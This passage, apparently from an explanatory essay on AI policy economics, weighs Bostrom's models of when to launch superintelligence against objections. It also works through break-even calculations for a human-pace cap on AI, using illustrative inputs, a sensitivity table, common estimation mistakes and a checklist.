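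| Who or what counts | Yearly chance of death or extinction while waiting | Yearly fall in AI risk that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 1.93 points |
| Average person at the real death rate | 0.78% | 0.55 points |
| An 80-year-old | 6% | 4.7 points |
| A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | None |
| Survival of humanity | 0.1% | 0.08 points |

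Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. If other dangers bring a 0.3% chance of extinction each year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches 2.8%. Selfish people should accept higher risks, since they will soon die anyway. Spreading safety techniques could therefore backfire, because a developer who would have held back at a 30% risk might launch at 15%.

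The case for waiting is far stronger if future people count as much as present ones. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of that future, so a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

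Shulman and Thornley's objection applies here, since voters would not accept the sacrifices that such a sum requires. In a discussion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom similarly said he thinks governments behave more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they were neutral between those citizens and everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that governments plan far ahead for nuclear waste and climate change, and that almost any politician would see the end of humanity as terrible even if everyone alive today died happy. Both can be right, because people may care about the survival of humanity without giving future generations equal weight.

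Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the wait. One commenter suggested letting people give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for this purpose. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model then allows a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. People alive today lose little compared with the gain in safety, because their life expectancy changes slowly with the launch date near the date that maximizes it.

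In the basic model, a healthy 20-year-old loses nothing by waiting a year, even if safety research makes no progress, because they already have the death rate that success would bring. An 80-year-old should want to launch much sooner. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many people think policy should give extra weight to the worse off, and he argues that this would usually shorten the best wait.

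The conclusion changes if a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from success. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people probably dislike the illness and loneliness of old age rather than the extra years themselves. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

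The same conflict could make a pause last too long. Bostrom warns that if the officials who set the date are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch again.

### Consent, inequality and other ways to live longer

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the framework itself. He says counting only people alive today lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. The model also values people's wellbeing but largely ignores their other preferences. Häggström thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

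Häggström is right that the models can't settle who should decide. But he offers no survey to support his guess about preferences. The case he singles out, in which launching immediately is best despite a 95% risk, also arises only if safety research achieves nothing and people don't discount the future. With 3% discounting, the best choice in that case is never to launch.

Bostrom had answered similar complaints in the discussion of his paper. He wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, but he thinks it may be one part of a sound view and is worth studying separately. He says the patient still decides about the operation, and an analysis of the risks can inform that decision. In the paper, he also expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier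 one for their grandparents' sake. This argument doesn't cover people who care about descendants not yet born.

Another objection is that the benefits may go to few people. The basic model gives everyone 1,400 years. If only one person in ten got the treatment and the rest lived as they do now, the average life after success would be 176 years, and the highest catastrophe risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97% to 77%. If one in a hundred got it, that limit would be 25%. Even these averages are misleading, because the people left out gain no years. In the model, any risk above zero makes an immediate launch worse for them than never launching. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who gains from AI.

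Some critics go further and fear that a few powerful people could use superintelligence to subjugate everyone else permanently. The models include no outcome worse than death. Adding one would raise the value of any wait that made it less likely, but waiting does not prevent it if the same few people still end up controlling the AI.

A related objection is that the model averages over chances, so it treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of half of humanity in return for long lives for the other half. Most people would regard the certain deaths as mass murder. But they would leave survivors to rebuild, so anyone who cares about later generations should find the gamble even worse. Bostrom replies that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That explains only why the certain deaths seem worse, and gives no reason to accept the gamble.

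Critics also complain that the paper neglects ways of living longer without superintelligence. Bostrom does test a fall in death rates before the launch. If they dropped to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system existed, the best pause for a 50% risk of catastrophe would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the scenario with the burst of safety progress. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and his main results assume none happens. If ordinary medicine merely halved the model's 2.5% annual death rate, a 20% risk would have to fall by only 4.6% a year, instead of 9.6%, to make waiting worthwhile.

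In his replies, Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that progress has been slow and that treatments may be too expensive to reach most people. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, so that people have better tools during the pause. Some critics also suggest preserving people's bodies or brains at low temperatures until medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks today's methods may already work, but very few people use them.

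### How a wait differs from a human-pace cap

In these models, people who wait for superintelligence get none of its benefits until launch. Under a human-pace cap, AI would still help to discover drugs, run trials and make people richer, but more slowly. To apply the waiting rule to a cap, an analyst should replace *m₀* with the death rate under the cap. If capped AI halved the death rate, the required fall in a 20% risk would be 4.6% a year, as if ordinary medicine had done so.

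The models also overstate the loss from a cap that applies only to the use of existing AI. In Bostrom's model, someone who dies during the wait loses 1,400 years of life. If a cap delays a cancer drug by two years, patients who die in those two years lose the years the drug would have given them, perhaps five or ten, and everyone who falls ill later still gets it. The 1,400 years should count only if the cap delays superintelligence, and then only in proportion to the chance that superintelligence would provide them.

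Bostrom models a single wait before a single launch, though he acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive gradually and expects his conclusions to carry over. But a research cap slows both the approach to superintelligence and its arrival, while he advises hurrying through the first and slowing down for the second. Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and a cap makes the work take 1.5 times as long. The extra two and a half years reduce the risk by about 12%. In his scenario with the burst of progress, a 1.3-year pause after the system exists reduces it by 48%.

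A human-pace cap might do better than that, because most of its delay would come late and its checks might catch faults. Neither advantage appears in these models, where risk falls over time regardless of how people use that time.

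## A worked comparison with numbers, and the common mistakes

The models of waiting find the best date for a single launch. For a cap that lasts a fixed number of years, an analyst can use the ledger, which weighs the value of the risk removed against the delayed benefits and the added risks. Nobody knows how much risk a five-year US cap on AI-driven change would remove, for example, so it makes sense to first calculate the risk reduction needed to break even and then ask whether the cap could achieve it.

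### The inputs

Some inputs to the calculation below are public statistics. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the US population at 341.8 million in July 2025. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives a world population of about 8.2 billion and 63 million deaths in 2025. The calculation uses 62 million deaths, which follows from Bostrom's daily figure. It values a statistical life at a round $10 million, well below DOT's $14.2 million, and the lower value makes the cap look slightly worse.

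The losses in this example are hypothetical. Suppose AI at full pace would add 2% to US output in each of the five years and produce medicines that save 200,000 American lives a year. The cap holds back half of the added output and delays half of the medicines by two years. These assumptions about AI are generous. Gieringer credited all the new drugs from 1950 to 1977 with preventing 100,000 to 204,000 American deaths a year, so the delayed medicines alone would save about as many lives as a whole generation of drugs.

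| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 340 million | Sourced, rounded |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | Sourced, rounded down |
| US GDP | $30 trillion a year | Sourced, rounded |
| Output held back by the cap | 1% of GDP a year for five years | Illustrative |
| Medicines held back by the cap | 100,000 American lives a year, for two years | Illustrative |
| World population | 8.2 billion | Sourced |
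| Deaths worldwide | 62 million a year | Sourced |
| Risk added by the cap | 0.1 percentage points | Illustrative |

The value to Americans of removing one percentage point of catastrophe risk is

*340 million people × $10 million × 1% = $34 trillion*

An earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow offers a way to check this. In it, Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid Covid-19 if it would otherwise have killed 0.44% of them. Simple multiplication gives 50% of GDP for the same risk. The model's figure is probably lower partly because most of the people who died of Covid-19 were old. If the lower figure also held for AI, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth about $19 trillion.

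### Case A: lost output only

The cap costs 1% of GDP, or $0.3 trillion, in each of five years. The break-even risk reduction is

*$1.5 trillion ÷ $34 trillion per point = 0.044 points*

A cap that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.95% would therefore be worth its cost. That reduction would save 150,000 American lives on average. If each percentage point of risk reduction were valued at $19 trillion, the break-even would be 0.08 points. No forecaster can tell a 10% risk from a 9.95% one, so the lost output alone isn't enough reason to reject such a cap. Opponents have to argue that it would remove almost no risk, or that it would add some.

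### Case B: later medicines as well

The late medicines cost another 200,000 lives, worth $2 trillion. The total is $3.5 trillion, and the break-even rises to

*$3.5 trillion ÷ $34 trillion per point = 0.10 points*

The medicines account for more than half of the loss, even though they arrive only two years late. Exempting medical research from the cap would bring the break-even back down to 0.04 points.

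### Case C: the whole world, counted in lives

Case C makes the most favorable assumption about AI, which is that full pace would soon end nearly all deaths. It leaves out dollars and counts lives on both sides. Each year of complete delay then costs 62 million lives, and the cap has to lower the chance that everyone dies by

*62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 points*

for every year of delay. Five years of complete delay would cost 310 million lives and need a reduction of 3.8 points.

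Counting lives is fair only if a person who dies during the delay loses as much as a person who dies in the catastrophe. That holds if the medicine lets everyone live for centuries. If it adds only ten years, a person who dies waiting loses ten years, while the average victim of a catastrophe loses 50, the 40 they had left and the ten they would have gained. The break-even then falls from 0.76 to 0.15 points a year. It also falls if the medicine may never arrive. With a one-in-ten chance that full pace would end nearly all deaths, the break-even is 0.08 points for each year of complete delay.

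### Adding a countervailing risk

In the earlier example, the cap had a working exemption for pandemic defence, but slower detection of disease still added 0.1 points to the chance of an equally deadly pandemic. In each case, the same 0.1 points increases the amount by which the cap has to reduce AI risk.

| Case | Cost of the delay | Break-even without added risk, points | Break-even with added risk, points |
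|---|---|---|---|
| A: lost output | $1.5 trillion | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| B: lost output and later medicines | $3.5 trillion | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C: one year of complete delay, worldwide | 62 million lives | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| C: five years of complete delay, worldwide | 310 million lives | 3.8 | 3.9 |

In Case A, the added risk costs $3.4 trillion, more than twice as much as the lost output. Ordinary harms matter far less. If slower security fixes let criminals steal an extra $50 billion a year, the loss over five years would raise the break-even by only 0.007 points.

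### Which input changes the verdict

The verdict also depends on how much risk the cap removes, which the analyst has to assume. The next table starts from Case B with the added risk and changes one input at a time. It shows the verdict for a cap that removes 1 point of AI risk and for one that removes 0.25 points.

The five rows with a discount rate need assumptions about dates. Each year's lost output is counted at the end of that year, and the extra deaths from delayed medicines come in years nine and ten. The catastrophe and the added danger both come in year ten unless the row gives another date.

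| Input changed | Reduction needed, points | Worth it if the cap removes 1 point? | Worth it if it removes 0.25 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Life worth $14.2 million (DOT) | 0.19 | Yes | Yes |
| Life worth $6.6 million (low HHS estimate) | 0.23 | Yes | Yes |
| Life worth $0.75 million (implied by asteroid defence) | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Discount rate of 3% | 0.21 | Yes | Yes |
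| Discount rate of 7% | 0.23 | Yes | Yes |
| Discount rate of 7%, catastrophe in 30 years | 0.61 | Yes | No |
| Cap delays a quarter of AI's benefits | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Cap delays all of AI's benefits | 0.31 | Yes | No |
| Output falls further behind each year, gap closes ten years after the cap ends (5% discount rate) | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| Output falls further behind each year, gap never closes (5% discount rate) | 1.34 | No | No |
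| Added risk of 0.3 points | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| Added risk of 0.9 points | 1.00 | No, narrowly | No |

The official values of a statistical life all give almost the same answer, because the value multiplies the lives lost to late medicines as well as the lives lost in a catastrophe. Changing it affects only how those lives compare with lost output, and in Case C it cancels out entirely. Even for the weaker cap, the verdict changes only with a figure as low as the one Chevalier derived from asteroid defence.

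The discount rate has little effect when the costs and the catastrophe fall within the same ten years, but it matters when the catastrophe is distant. At 7%, a catastrophe in 30 years counts for about a quarter as much as one in ten years, so the cap has to remove far more risk to be worth its cost.

The assumption about lost output deserves more scrutiny than any other cost input, because lost output could be far larger than any other cost in the table. Case A assumes a loss of 1% of GDP a year that stops when the cap ends. In the growth example based on Jones and Summers, a cap that allowed half of AI's boost to productivity left output a further 0.9% behind each year, and the gap remained after the cap ended. Five such years would cost about $25 trillion if the economy never caught up, compared with $1.5 trillion in Case A.

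For most of the table, though, the result depends on which of the last two columns applies. A cap that removes 1 point of risk passes 11 of the 13 tests, and one that removes 0.25 points fails seven. Refining the value of life or the discount rate is a poor use of an analyst's time until the estimate of risk removed is better than a guess.

### What the cap has to achieve at 1, 10 and 75% risk

The break-even figures are much smaller than any published estimate of AI risk, which range from 5% to 75%, but those estimates cover the whole risk and a cap removes only part of it. The next table converts each break-even figure, including the 0.1 points of added risk, into the share of the full-pace risk the cap has to remove.

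| Case | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lost output | 14% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| B: lost output and later medicines | 20% | 2% | 0.3% |
| C: one year of complete delay | 85% | 8% | 0.4% |
| C: five years of complete delay | Impossible | 36% | 1.4% |

The figures for Case C assume that people benefit from AI's medicines only if they survive AI. A year's delay therefore gives up less when the risk of catastrophe is greater. Before the added risk is counted, the delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.69 percentage points to be worthwhile when that risk is 10%, and by 0.19 points when it is 75%, instead of 0.76. Five years of complete delay can't be worthwhile in Case C when the risk is 1%, because the delay would cause more deaths on average than a 1% risk of catastrophe would.

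Safety measures tend to remove a share of the danger, so the percentage points they remove depend on the initial risk. Suppose a cap cuts the hazard rate by 5% throughout. A 1% risk would fall by 0.05 points, a 10% risk by 0.47 points and a 75% risk by 1.8 points. In Cases A and B, the cap fails at the 1% risk and passes easily at the other two. In Case C, it justifies a year of complete delay only at the 75% risk.

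Gan's model allows a similar comparison for a much stronger measure. The 12-month pause he uses to set safety productivity leaves 37% of the total hazard. It cuts a 75% risk by 35 points, and by the same arithmetic it would cut a 10% risk by 6.2 points and a 1% risk by 0.63. All of these exceed the 0.20 points Case B requires. But these figures assume that the pause comes at the best possible time and that safety research continues steadily throughout. The lag on the models used for AI research, the rule closest to a human-pace cap, raised the risk when safety research was a quarter as productive. A cap that raises risk fails the comparison at every level of baseline risk, however little it costs. Gan reports both the services customers lose and the risk that remains, but doesn't convert one into the other.

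The baseline also depends on whom the analyst asks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues, asked 1,321 researchers one version of its question about extinction or permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. An analyst who gives each researcher equal weight should use the mean, because expected losses depend on the average of the possible risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard University and got a mean of 50.5% before the event. People who go to a talk on AI risk are probably more worried about it than others, so their average is a poor guide to the danger.

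A forecast may also describe an event much smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert on its panel in May and June 2026 saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%. Preventing a 62% chance of a $100 billion loss is worth $62 billion, under 2% of the cost in Case B. An analyst who treated the same 62% as a chance of extinction would value preventing it at more than $2,000 trillion.

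### Common mistakes

A delay as long as the cap is a sign that an estimate has treated a slowdown as a halt. In Case C, 310 million lives are lost to a five-year halt. If the cap instead makes the work take 1.5 times as long, researchers finish 3.3 years' worth of full-pace work in five years and end up 1.7 years behind. The loss is then about 100 million lives, and less if trials or factories were already the slowest step.

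Some estimates count delayed benefits as lost. An estimate makes this mistake if its total keeps growing as the analyst extends the period, long after the medicines would have arrived under the cap. In Case B, treating the medicines as never arriving would put the cost at $1 trillion a year for ever, or $33 trillion at a 3% discount rate, and raise the break-even from 0.10 to 1.02 points. Some benefits really would be lost, because firms drop projects that have become too slow. If firms abandoned one in ten of the medicines for good, the break-even would be about 0.20 points.

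Supporters of a cap make the opposite error when they credit it with removing the whole risk. They use one probability of catastrophe, but the estimate needs two, one with the cap and one without. At $34 trillion per percentage point, removing a 10% risk would be worth $340 trillion, while a cap that lowers the risk by 0.25 points is worth $8.5 trillion, 40 times less. A cap that only postpones a catastrophe is also worth much less than one that prevents it.

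One mistake is to use different populations on the two sides of a comparison without stating it. Dividing 62 million deaths worldwide by 340 million Americans gives a break-even of 18 points a year, which is 24 times too high. Comparing lost output in the United States with lives worldwide is the same error in reverse, and it lowers the break-even in Case A to 0.002 points. The quickest test is to check how many people each total covers.

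An analysis that leaves out the risks a cap adds is easy to spot, because every safety entry in it lowers the risk. In Case A this mistake makes the break-even less than a third of what it should be. Opponents of a cap sometimes do the reverse and list every way it could backfire without giving any probabilities, so their list can't show that the cap does more harm than good.

The last mistake is to ignore the value of keeping a choice reversible. According to Jones's summary, Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can be best to delay a technology with large costs and benefits if the costs are irreversible. A cap preserves the choice because a government can lift it, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. An estimate makes this mistake if it adds up all five years at the start and doesn't allow for the government changing its mind along the way.

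Suppose there is an even chance that the AI systems under the cap are dangerous. If they are, the full five years remove 0.2 points of risk, worth $6.8 trillion. If they aren't, the cap removes nothing. Either way it costs $0.7 trillion a year, as in Case B, and it adds no risk. A government that commits to five years expects a benefit of $3.4 trillion for a cost of $3.5 trillion, so the cap narrowly fails. If one year is enough to find out which kind of systems they are, the government can lift the cap when they prove safe. It then expects to gain $1.3 trillion:

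*0.5 × ($6.8 trillion − $3.5 trillion) − 0.5 × $0.7 trillion = $1.3 trillion*

The gain depends on the government acting on what it learns. Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests, which are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response. If officials would keep the cap regardless of the evidence, the analyst should use the first calculation. A government that starts at full pace can also adopt a cap later, but only as long as nothing irreversible has happened and the systems are still under control.

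### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. Find the probability of catastrophe with the cap and without it. If the estimate gives only one, calculate the break-even and judge whether the cap could reach it.
2. Read the definition of the catastrophe and the period it covers. A forecast of an accident that kills 50 people says little about extinction.
3. Ask what would lower the risk: faults that people catch, safety research during the extra time, or only a later date.
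4. Compare the length of the delay with the length of the cap, and check which other steps would have held the work up anyway.
5. Extend the period of the count by ten years. If the losses from a temporary delay keep growing, the estimate treats them as permanent and should explain why.
6. Check that both sides cover the same people and use the same discount rate.
7. Look for at least one risk that the cap increases, with a number attached.
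8. Find out when the government would review the cap, and what evidence would make it loosen or tighten the rule.
9. Halve and double the risk reduction before changing anything else. If the verdict flips, the estimate is only as good as the evidence for that one number.
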